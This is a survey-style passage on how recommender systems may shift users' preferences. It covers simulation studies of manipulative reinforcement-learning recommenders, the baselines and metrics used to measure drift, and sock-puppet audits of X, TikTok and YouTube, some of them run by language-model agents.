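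A wrong choice model can lead the procedure to wrong estimates of users' preferences. Suppose a user choosing between a gardening post and a football post values the gardening post 0.5 more. With β at 1, they will pick the gardening post 62% of the time. If they later become more decisive, so that β rises to 2, they will pick it 73% of the time even though their preferences haven't changed. An auditor who still assumed β was 1 would conclude that the difference in value had doubled to 1.0.

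Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong choice model still gave estimates close to the best possible ones, while larger errors made the estimates worse. The errors also made the model worse at predicting choices, which is a useful but unreliable warning sign that a platform could observe. In the gardening example, the right and wrong explanations both predict that the user will pick the gardening post 73% of the time, so choices from that menu alone could not distinguish them.

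### Scoring a shift against random recommendations

The baseline is a recommender that ignores the user and offers menus with the same mix of content as the catalogue. The changes in preference that happen under it are the natural preference shifts. The study measures how far a personalised system departs from them with this formula, where the sum runs over the steps:

D = Σ E[x·u(P) − x·u(B)]

In each term, x is the item the user chose under the personalised system, u(P) is their preference at that moment, and u(B) is the preference they would have had by then under random recommendations. If someone picks a gardening video and values it at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.2 after the same time with random recommendations, that step adds 0.7.

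D differs from the induced preference shift Δ. It covers only the items the user chose, so it misses any change in taste for other items. Although the study calls D a distance, it can also be negative, if the user would have liked the chosen items more with the preferences they would have developed under the baseline.

To train a system to avoid large shifts, the researchers subtract two such penalties from its engagement score, one relative to the user's starting preferences u(0) and one relative to the natural ones. Since engagement also appears inside each penalty, the result simplifies to a weighted sum of three scores for the same chosen items:

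Σ E[x·u(P) + w₁ x·u(0) + w₂ x·u(B)]

In the experiments, the objective gives equal weight to the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, so the system does best with items that suit all three. Unlike a path-specific objective, this one leaves the incentive to change preferences in place and counters it with a penalty.

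### Engagement gained by changing users

The researchers simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and used 7,500 to train the network and the rest to check it. They compared two kinds of recommender. The myopic one maximises the value of the user's next choice. The other uses reinforcement learning, which finds a strategy by trial and error, to maximise the total value over all the steps. They trained each kind with and without the penalties.

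Each score below is the total over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 runs in which the researchers used the users' true preferences. Each choice scores between −1 and 1, so the totals could range from −10 to 10. The last column, D, is the first score minus the third.

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences (engagement) | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by natural preferences | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
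| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The reinforcement learning system gets clearly higher engagement than the myopic system. But judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the same items score about −0.1 per choice, a slight dislike on balance. The system gets its high engagement by moving users towards tastes it can satisfy more easily.

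The penalties reduced D from 8.58 to 0.71. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by almost 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the ordinary myopic system's. A company that ranks its recommenders by engagement would have a strong reason not to adopt the penalised system.

The myopic system also shifted its users' preferences, with a D of 3.70, although it gained nothing from their later tastes. A comparison with the baseline would flag both unpenalised systems, but it couldn't show that only one had an incentive to change its users.

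Real auditors would have to estimate these scores. When the researchers used their trained network instead of the true preferences, it still ranked the penalised reinforcement learning system above the unpenalised one, but its estimates were far from the true values. It scored the unpenalised system's choices at 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.09. It estimated D at 3.53, less than half the true value of 8.58. An auditor using this network would have picked the safer system but seriously underestimated the harm the other one did.

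The conditions also favoured the method. In half of the training histories, the recommender offered the random menu 80% of the time, so the training data included plenty of behaviour close to the baseline. A platform's logs might contain almost only personalised menus, and the network would then have to extrapolate to how people behave without them.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Shifting users' preferences could raise the average value of their choices largely because of assumptions programmed into the simulation. Carroll and colleagues made β, which controls how consistently a user chooses, depend on where the user's preference points, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. By their formula, a user at 80° who chooses from an evenly mixed menu gets an average value of about 0.45 per choice, while a user at 270° gets about 0.86 because they choose more consistently.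 The users started at around 130°. With random recommendations they drifted mostly towards 80°, the nearer peak, but reinforcement learning drove them to the higher peak at 270°.

This turns Russell's hypothesis about predictable users into an assumption. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will be like this. The experiment therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find and use a profitable way of changing people if one exists, but not whether one exists on real platforms.

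A second simulation has the same limit but shows the strategy more clearly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a system that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A simulated user's preferences are their chances of clicking on posts from each type of source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises, up to 75%, and the same happens in reverse for right-wing users. This rule is a simplified version of research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

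This setup can reward a system for first showing posts that the user rarely clicks on. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post raises the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fifth. If the user's preferences stayed the same, 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If the system instead started with four right-wing posts, those would get only 0.4 clicks but would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the 75% limit, and the remaining 26 left-wing posts would then get 19.5.

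The researchers trained a recommender on five such users with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. Its only inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts to identify their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts for about a quarter of the session, despite the low click rate, and mainly left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used the same strategy on partisan users who were not included in training. The centrist user, whom the polarisation rule does not affect, mostly got centrist posts.

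The centrist user is a useful control because it shows that the detour depended on the recommender's ability to change the person. But manipulation wasn't necessary for a good score. A simple recommender got a similar reward by choosing posts at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with whichever source had got the most clicks. The researchers used a version of Q-learning that provably converges to the best strategy, however small its advantage, and it still learned the manipulative strategy each time they retrained it. The deep-learning versions that large platforms would need have no such guarantee, so they might converge to a harmless strategy that works almost as well.

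Kasirzadeh and Evans also use a different baseline to define tampering: a world where recommendations can't affect preferences. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same training in that world would have led it to recommend something different in at least one situation. This baseline is for comparing two versions of the recommender, whereas a random feed is for comparing users. A programmer can create such a world in a simulation by deleting the polarisation rule, but a platform can't make its real users immune to influence.

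The difference matters here because random recommendations would polarise these users too. A random feed would show a left-wing user about ten right-wing posts out of 30. The trained system shows most of its right-wing posts in a phase lasting seven or eight steps. By the end of the session, the random feed could have polarised the user as much as the trained system did. A comparison of final preferences might then find an induced preference shift close to zero, even though the trained system was exploiting the effect at every opportunity.

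### How the assumed dynamics drive the result

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a rule simple enough to solve with algebra. Preferences and items are again vectors of length 1, and p·q is how much a user with preference p likes item q. After the user sees the item, their preference becomes

p + η (p·q) q,

rescaled to length 1, where η controls how strongly a single item affects them. If they like the item, they move towards it. If they dislike it, p·q is negative and they move away. This tendency for people to grow more favourable to what they already agree with, and more hostile to what they don't, is known as biased assimilation.

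Suppose a user likes an item at 0.5, η is 0.1, and the system shows only that item. Their liking for it rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. For a user who starts at −0.5, it falls to −0.83 and then −0.97.

Under this rule, a recommender needs very little information about its users' tastes, because it can pick any item a person likes even slightly and repeat it until they love it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total satisfaction lost by doing this, compared with a perfect match at every step, stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the system gives each user the available item closest to their taste, people with similar but distinct tastes all converge on the same item, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

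People also get bored, which has the opposite effect. We can model boredom crudely by reversing the sign of the update in the example above. The user's liking for the item then falls from 0.5 to 0.20 after ten showings, and a system designed to keep their attention would have to offer variety. Only the assumed psychology differs between the two cases. A simulation with biased assimilation will tend to show personalisation entrenching tastes, while one with boredom may show repetition weakening them.

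Biased assimilation also raises a problem for the random baseline. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that if everyone sees the same sequence of items chosen uniformly at random, the population eventually splits into two opposed camps with near certainty. Such a feed uses no data about anyone, but it would be odd to call the resulting preferences natural in the sense of undisturbed. The proof covers only the very long run and a shared sequence, so it doesn't show that a few months of separately drawn random items would polarise real people. It does show that random recommendations can have large effects of their own, which a comparison with the random baseline would subtract from the personalised system's effects.

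A personalised system may even change preferences less than a random one does. Dean and Morgenstern find that a carefully weighted random mix of items can leave a user's preferences unchanged, whereas repeatedly showing the item closest to the user's taste gradually pulls them towards it. If a user's taste lies halfway between cookery and gardening, for instance, showing both at random can keep it there. The mix works only if the catalogue is rich enough and each new item affects people less than the one before. The system also has to know the user's starting preferences to set the weights, so the feed that changes preferences least in this model is a personalised one.

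It is therefore important to know which preference dynamics are realistic. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) proposes deriving the rules for how preferences change from psychological effects, then testing their predictions on data from deployed recommenders, though it does not run these tests. It also criticises an earlier model in which the system's estimate of a user's preferences directly changes those preferences, because in reality an estimate can affect a user only through what the system shows them.

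### Drift with fixed tastes

Some simulation studies report a drift in preferences even though the simulated users' preferences never change. In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,000 users and a catalogue in which half the items were harmful and half were neutral. Some users had consumed mostly neutral items, some mostly harmful ones, and others a mixture. The recommender finds items for each user from the choices of people with similar histories, so the mixed group's choices can lead it to recommend harmful items to people who had mostly avoided them.

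At each step, a user either picks from the recommended list or searches the whole catalogue. Those who use the list may follow the recommender's scores or their own tastes. The study's baseline is an "organic model" in which users choose from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes and an imperfect idea of what each item is like, so nobody is given random items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) likewise uses a model of autonomous choice, which draws on popular items, the user's past purchases and unfamiliar items, and describes it as "less arbitrary than random choice". Such a baseline is closer than random choice to life without a recommender, but the programmer has to assume how people search.

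Coppolillo and colleagues propose two measures of drift. The simpler one, Delta Target Consumption, is the change in the share of harmful items in a user's history. If 10 of a user's first 100 items were harmful and 30 of their next 100 are, the harmful share of their history rises from 10% to 20%, a change of 10 percentage points.

The other, the Algorithmic Drift Score, is meant to show whether a user tends to get stuck in harmful content. The researchers run each simulation of 100 steps 50 times and record how often the user goes from one item to another. They then simulate random walks along these recorded routes and calculate

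Pr(H|H) · Pr(H|N) − Pr(N|N) · Pr(N|H),

where Pr(H|N), for example, is the probability that a walk starting at a neutral item ends at a harmful one. The score runs from −1 for a user whose walks always end at neutral items to 1 for one whose walks always end at harmful items. If 20% of walks from neutral items and 30% of walks from harmful items end at harmful ones, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5.

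Under the organic model, both measures stayed almost constant across populations with different mixes of users. With the recommender, they changed, most of all when the mixed group was largest and users followed recommendations most closely. When the researchers made users pick more items purely at random, Delta Target Consumption changed slightly but the Algorithmic Drift Score did not, which suggests that the Algorithmic Drift Score is less sensitive to stray clicks.

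But in this simulation each choice updates only the user's history, and the vector that represents their tastes never changes. The induced preference shift is therefore zero in every run, whatever the values of the two measures. A user who follows the recommender's scores completely can consume far more harmful content without coming to want it. The measures are useful for describing behaviour, since a rise in harmful consumption can matter whether or not tastes have changed, but they can't support the paper's conclusion about preference drift.

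The simulated users also follow recommendations unusually closely, choosing from the recommended list at least 90% of the time. In the news app that Park audited, the logged recommendations accounted for only some of people's clicks.

### Applying the estimates to real users

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses Carroll and colleagues' method, or a similar one, to estimate induced preference shifts from real users' data. Several similar studies lack either a baseline or a record of how preferences changed.

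*MEMOIR* (2026) measured how the categories of products that people reviewed on Amazon changed from one period to the next. The average divergence was 0.795, where 0 would mean that someone reviewed the same mix of categories in both periods. For the typical user, every product reviewed in each period was new. The paper takes this as confirmation that preferences evolve for most people, but someone who buys a laptop in spring and a coat in autumn may have had the same tastes all year, and few people need to review the same product twice. Without a comparison group, the figures also can't show how much of the change came from Amazon's recommendations.

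*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) studies whether Amazon's recommender has made it harder over time for readers to change their taste in books. This directly tests whether a commercial system makes people more predictable, but the paper compares different years of the same system, so a trend could come from changes in the readers or in the books on sale. It also has only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender used.

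Park had users' declared interests from only a single point in time, with no dates for any changes. Zielnicki and colleagues account for the influence of recommendations when they estimate what Netflix users like, but they measure the effect of recommendations on viewing choices, not on tastes. They also point out that economists have long struggled to separate the effect of past choices on later ones from lasting differences in taste, and any estimate of induced shifts would have to separate them too.

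A platform could go further with a small experiment. It would log complete menus as well as clicks, ideally from several different recommenders, and randomly assign a group of users to a feed of random items. Researchers could train the model without that group's data and then test how well it predicts the group's choices each month. Poor predictions would show that the estimated natural preference shifts were unreliable, but good predictions would be encouraging rather than conclusive, because inferring preferences from choices would still depend on the assumed choice model.

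## Sock-puppet audits of what platforms show

Outside researchers rarely see a platform's logs and can't move its users to a random feed, but they can open their own accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts. A real person's feed depends on what the person does as well as on the platform, whereas researchers decide in advance how these sock puppets behave. The audits also don't need the platform's cooperation, as Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems*.

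### How an audit works

Three audits published in 2026 show the range of the method. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, compared the two main feeds on X. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tracked which videos TikTok recommended over two weeks. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, looked at the comments below the videos. An audit of this kind has eight steps, although not every study takes all of them:

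1. Create the accounts. Each needs its own email address and has to pass the platform's sign-up checks.
2. Fix the location and profile. A proxy server makes the account appear to be in a chosen place, and the researchers pick its birth date and display name.
3. Seed an interest. Pecher and colleagues' accounts searched TikTok for phrases such as "flat earth experiments", then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos.
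4. Check that the platform has learned the interest.
5. Interact by a rule, such as watching every video on the chosen topic to the end and skipping the rest.
6. Record everything the platform shows.
7. Label the content by topic, political leaning or tone.
8. Compare the result with a control, such as a fresh account, an account that differs in one respect, or the same account's chronological feed.

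The fourth step is easy to neglect. In a pilot, Yan and Wu had accounts passively watch partisan videos, and TikTok hardly personalised their feeds. An audit of those accounts would have found no political personalisation, but only because TikTok had not inferred their politics. In the main experiment, the accounts searched for five partisan channels a day and watched ten videos from each, for at least three days. The researchers then requested each account's recommendations from TikTok's servers without playing the videos, which would have added to the account's history. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and its own side's videos outnumbered the other side's. Of the 20 trained accounts, 17 passed. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For the right-leaning accounts, 41%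 were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning.

### An audit of X run by language models

Sock puppets traditionally follow scripts, which might tell them to watch any video with a certain hashtag. Morosini and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to control them instead. They wrote 14 personas, each combining an age, gender, race, education and US location with a political type defined by the Pew Research Center. For every post, GPT-4o received the persona description and the post, and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

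The plan was to run 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in total, but failed sign-up checks reduced this to 826. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election, and recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts. Each account had eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on the ranked "For You" feed and four on the "Following" feed, which was still chronological.

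The accounts also served to test how X responds to a user's visible attributes. If a young user and an old user get different feeds, the reason could be their ages or the different things they click on. To separate these, the researchers gave all accounts with the same persona the same instructions, and changed the age, gender or location that X could see on some of them. They define the platform's response as

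Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the rule by which the account reacts to posts, S is the visible attribute, and Y describes the posts shown, such as the share that are toxic. If a profile aged 25 gets 5% toxic posts and one aged 55 with the same instructions gets 6%, the response is one percentage point. This is a difference in exposure and is unrelated to the induced preference shift, despite the similar symbol.

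The formula holds the rule fixed, but the actions can still differ. If X shows the older profile different posts, the same rule will lead to different likes, and X will respond to those likes too. The measured difference includes all of these effects.

### What the ranked feed added

Morosini and colleagues compared the two feeds using the amplification ratio, which Twitter's researchers had devised for an experiment on real users. It is expressed here as a percentage change. For example, toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and were amplified by 39.2%, so they made up about 5.4% of the ranked feed. In the table, † marks estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero.

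| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%† | −1.4%† | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%† |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%† | −11.0% | +38.4% |

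Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but political posts increased most in absolute terms, from 38% of the feed to about 43%.

A ranked feed can differ from a chronological one without being personalised, for instance if it pushes the same popular posts to everyone. The amplification of right-leaning posts seems to be a general effect of this kind, because it was almost the same for both groups of accounts. But the ranked feed showed left-leaning accounts far more toxic posts than the chronological feed did, and showed right-leaning accounts no more, so X's ranking must have depended on something about the accounts.

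An oddity of the simulated behaviour may explain the amplification. Reading replies made up 57% of the agents' actions, and the prompt described it as a way to find out what other people think of a post. If left-leaning personas often opened the replies to hostile posts, X may have treated this as a sign of interest and shown them more such posts. The study did not test this explanation, but Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's habits may have affected the level of amplification.

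X also influenced the chronological feed. Before the experiment, the agents chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, and during it they together followed only 13 more authors. If X's suggestions leaned to the right, they would have raised the share of right-leaning posts in the baseline, and the ratio would not show this. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the ratio combines the effect of ranking with that of a larger pool of posts.

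### Average effects that hide differences

Changing an account's visible age, gender or location made little difference on average. Morosini and colleagues tested the effect of each attribute on the six kinds of post in the table, and only two of the 18 effects were significant at the 5% level. An older profile increased the ranked feed's surplus of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced its surplus of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

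These averages could hide opposite effects on different personas. When the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. For each kind of post, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect on any persona. An auditor looking for discrimination would have missed this evidence by reporting only the averages.

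Morosini and colleagues conclude that the same change to a profile can have opposite effects on different users, but the changes they made differed between personas. One persona moved from Arizona to Texas and another from Massachusetts to California. One aged from under 30 to over 65, while another only moved up to the 30–49 bracket. These differences could explain some of the variation between personas. Each combination of persona and condition also had only about 15 working accounts, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

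### Users whose preferences cannot change

In any sock-puppet audit, the accounts' preferences are fixed by design. In an audit of X, GPT-4o chose each account's reactions using the same persona description for every post, with no record of earlier posts. After three weeks of polarising posts, an account therefore reacted to the next one as it would have on the first day, so the audit could measure only how X steers what accounts see.

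Giving the agents a memory would not solve the problem. Researchers could then ask each persona for its opinions before and after, but they would learn how a language model's answers depend on the text it is given. A study of preferences has to find out whether people respond in the same way.

When a real user's feed fills up with political videos, the platform may be following the user's growing interest or creating it. A sock puppet's preferences are fixed, so the same change in its feed must come from the platform or from the supply of videos. If recommendations change people's tastes by showing them more of something, an audit can test whether that extra exposure occurs. Finding no difference in exposure is evidence against this route, at least for users like the simulated ones, but finding one leaves open whether it changes people's tastes.

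### Two audits of TikTok

Pecher and colleagues wanted to know whether TikTok drives people towards polarising topics. They ran 68 accounts with US locations, most of them in September 2025, and gave them an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Each account took one side, except for four that took both sides on US politics. Cooking served as a neutral comparison topic. For up to an hour a day, the accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their interest and their side, as well as any cooking videos, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

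Of the 68 accounts, 32 began with equal numbers of cooking videos and videos on a polarising topic. Cooking videos soon dominated their feeds, and a further 25 videos on the polarising topic after three days hardly changed this. Another 32 accounts began with only one polarising topic, with eight accounts for each of the four topics. Over 15 days, the climate accounts received a total of 6 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the politics accounts 5,117. Political videos settled at around 60–80% of the politics accounts' recommendations.

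TikTok moved these accounts away from polarising material on three of the four topics, which Pecher and colleagues call a neutralising effect. The interaction rule probably contributed. The accounts liked every cooking video they came across, and each like prompted more cooking videos, whereas a person who cared only about vaccines would have scrolled past. Popularity may also be a cause, but the researchers doubt that it explains everything, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics are used about equally often.

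The cooking comparison also differs from a non-personalised baseline because the cooking videos were themselves personalised. Every account in the study was seeded with an interest, so the study can show that TikTok treats some interests differently from others, but not how far a personalised feed departs from an unpersonalised one.

Yan and Wu did include such a baseline. In April 2025 they compared their 17 successfully trained accounts with five fresh ones. On every account, they opened the same 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election and recorded the comments in order. They chose these videos because both sides argued in the comments.

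The researchers measured how much the set of top ten comments differed between any two accounts. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets that share nine of their ten comments have a distance of 0.18. The average distance was below 0.08 for every video, so most pairs of accounts saw the same ten comments. The order varied more. On over a quarter of the videos, it differed clearly more between groups (left- and right-leaning accounts, or trained and fresh ones) than within them. Trained and fresh accounts differed most on videos with many comments and with likes concentrated on a few of them.

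The evidence that the new order favoured each account's own side is much weaker. The researchers found 14 videos with strong reordering, but only five had a balanced enough mix of left-leaning and right-leaning comments to analyse, all from the public affairs channel C-SPAN. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top, while the pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent.

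### Conflicts with earlier audits

*How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (2023) identifies differences in method as one reason audits so often contradict each other. Timing is another, and either could explain the disagreement about politics on TikTok.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 sock-puppet experiments for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. According to Pecher and colleagues' summary, TikTok pushed even accounts with left-leaning histories towards right-leaning content, mostly through videos attacking the other party. The method has also found a left-leaning tilt, in the team's earlier audit of YouTube, which they mention in their account of the project, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. But Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok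 treated accounts on the two sides of US politics alike. Their four accounts interested in both sides mostly got videos opposing Donald Trump, and increasingly so over time.

Each finding could be right for its own period. A Democrat was president in 2024, and Trump was in office when the four accounts ran in January 2026. If TikTok's algorithm favours attacks on whoever is in power, it would have produced both tilts. Neither audit tests this idea, though Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain their result. Four accounts over nine days are also weak evidence for a general tilt.

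According to Yan and Wu, a six-week audit of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara found that both left- and right-leaning accounts saw mainly content from their own side. In Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, left-leaning accounts got no amplification of left-leaning posts. Both results can be true, because a feed can consist mainly of one side's posts because of the accounts the user follows, while the ranking adds posts from the other side.

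The audits also differ on which actions most affect TikTok's recommendations. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect, whereas the earlier studies it repeated had found that following the creator did. Yan and Wu's pilot suggests that watching alone is too weak a signal. Part of the explanation may be that TikTok did not register some actions taken on its website. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that the data TikTok released on the study's accounts, requested under European privacy law, included almost all of their viewing history but lacked most of their likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. Pecher and colleagues' accounts also used the website, so if TikTok was still ignoring likes made there, those accounts were in effect only watching videos.

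### Noise, detection and labelling errors

Two accounts that behave identically can get very different feeds. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* ran two identical accounts at the same time, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with 35% in one earlier study. An auditor who compared one left-leaning account with one right-leaning account would almost certainly find a difference, even if politics had no effect on the feeds. Yan and Wu address this problem by making comparisons within groups, and Morosini and colleagues do so by running multiple copies of each persona.

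The feeds of control accounts drift too. Personalised feeds tend to move from hugely popular videos to niche ones, so auditors sometimes use falling view counts as a sign of personalisation. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, the average view count fell by 70% for accounts that watched their favourite topics for longer, and by 64% for controls that watched every video for the same proportion of its length. Without the controls, the researchers would have attributed the whole fall to the accounts' interests.

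Platforms try to detect and remove fake accounts, which most of them forbid. Meßmer and Degeling warn that a recommender might recognise sock puppets and treat them differently from people. TikTok banned five accounts during the repeated TikTok audit and another 15 after the audit ended. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Morosini and colleagues tried to avoid detection by spacing out their accounts' actions and sign-ups, and found that the accounts in each condition stayed active for about the same length of time. TikTok banned none of Pecher and colleagues' accounts, though a platform can also restrict an account without telling its owner.

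Language models label most of the content in these audits, and they make mistakes. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 84% of Yan and Wu's test comments. They considered this accurate enough for choosing videos with arguments on both sides, but labelled the comments on the 14 strongly reordered videos by hand. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 identified a video's topic correctly at least 95% of the time and its stance at least 90% of the time. However, the test videos came from searches for each topic, which may have favoured clear-cut examples. The same model also decided which videos the accounts would like. If it mistook a video's stance, the account would signal the wrong preference to TikTok, and the video would also be miscounted in the results.

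Classifier errors matter most for rare content. Suppose that 2% of posts in a chronological feed and 3.5% in a ranked one are toxic, an amplification of 75%. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts in both feeds, the measured shares will be about 4% and 5.4%, and the measured amplification will fall to 37%. The gap between the feeds in percentage points would hardly change. An error that is more common in one feed, such as a failure to recognise sarcasm, could distort both measures.

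### Leakage between two feeds

Morosini and colleagues had every account read both feeds so that they compared like with like, but X may use what an account does in one feed to choose posts for the other. They argue that such leakage would make the feeds more alike and the amplification estimates too low. To check for it, they recalculated the estimates over increasingly long periods. Amplification of polarising posts fell from 48.4% on the first day to 32.8% over the first week, then stayed at about that level for the full period. They take this stability as a sign that leakage was unimportant.

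The check is weaker than it looks because each longer period includes the earlier days, and half of the accounts were active for 12 days or fewer. Any leakage in the first week would remain in all later figures.

Leakage can hardly have affected the chronological feed, since only new follows change what appears there and the agents made just 13 of them. It could have affected the ranked feed, making the two feeds either more or less alike. For example, an agent that kept opening the replies to political posts in its chronological feed might have led X to recommend even more politics in the ranked one. The researchers could have measured this effect by restricting some accounts to the ranked feed.

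### How closely the accounts resemble people

The agents on X were far more active than most people. They liked, followed or opened the replies on about 63% of posts, partly because the prompt told them to act at least once every five posts. They liked 5.8% of posts, while real users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommendations. The accounts were also all new, and X may rely more on profile details when it has little history. *Auditing the audits*, which tested sock-puppet methods on a simulated platform resembling Twitter, concludes that auditors need realistic settings, such as the number of friends and the length of sessions.

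Morosini and colleagues reply that their method needs only a fixed rule of behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation, not a faithful imitation of people. This works fairly well for comparing visible attributes, where any quirk that shifts the results equally in both conditions cancels out. It works less well for amplification, because the quirks help determine what the ranked feed contains. The figure of 80% more toxic posts comes from accounts that GPT-4o ran as left-leaning personas, and the figure for left-leaning people might be higher or lower.

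There is also some evidence that language-model agents lack the stable tastes that recommenders rely on. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, used ten weeks of posts and comments from Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, to try to predict which forums an agent would join next. Recommending the most popular forums worked better than some standard methods that learn each user's tastes, and the agents' descriptions of their own personas did not help. Predictions for people usually get worse over time as their interests drift, but predictions for these agents did not. The result does not carry over directly to audits, because Moltbook's agents have different instructions from an auditor's and the data don't include what they read. But it suggests that giving an agent a persona is not enough to make it choose content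 as a person with those traits would.

Even with a lifelike persona, an audit doesn't settle how far a feed reflects the user's choices rather than the algorithm's own effect. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, describe a common criticism of automated audits, which is that algorithms learn from what users choose, so researchers can't attribute amplification to the algorithm without controlling for user behaviour. Some auditors therefore build their bots from the viewing histories of real people.

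## YouTube bots that replay real viewing histories

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used bots to estimate how much of people's partisan viewing comes from YouTube's recommender and how much from their own choices. A counterfactual bot replays part of a real person's viewing history, then follows a fixed rule instead of the person's later choices.

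### What audits and panel studies lack

Earlier research on YouTube seemed to conflict. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 sock puppets for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The further the sock puppets followed the recommendations, the more of those recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels. Panel studies, which record what volunteers watch, suggested the opposite. A 2021 study, described in the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, found that radical videos became less common later in a viewing session, when recommendations had had more time to take effect.

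Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither panels nor audits include the comparison they need. A panel shows that someone watched ten far-right videos in a month, but not how many such videos YouTube recommended or what the person would have watched without recommendations. An audit shows what an account sees if it clicks on whatever YouTube recommends. Suppose 10% of that account's videos are far-right, and a person with the same history who ignored the recommendations would have watched 15%. The recommendations then reduced far-right viewing, but the audit can't show this because it doesn't measure what that person would watch.

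*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show that both kinds of result can be true at once. Its 600 simulated users had fixed tastes, and extreme videos appealed to only a few of them. After watching one far-right video, users who picked at random from their recommendations saw the far-right share of those recommendations rise from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Users who picked according to taste chose extreme videos no more often than they would have from the whole catalogue. An audit using bots that click at random would find the first result, and a panel study would find the second.

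### Four bots with the same past

The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 people in the United States from October 2021 to December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took sequences of 120 videos from the records of people who had watched at least 140. They grouped these sequences by the political leaning of the first 60 videos, so that later viewing could not affect the selection.

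Each video received its channel's partisan score, which was negative for the left and positive for the right. The average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 0.08. "Far right" meant a score more than two standard deviations above the average, so the label covers channels well to the right of most others, whether or not they are extremist.

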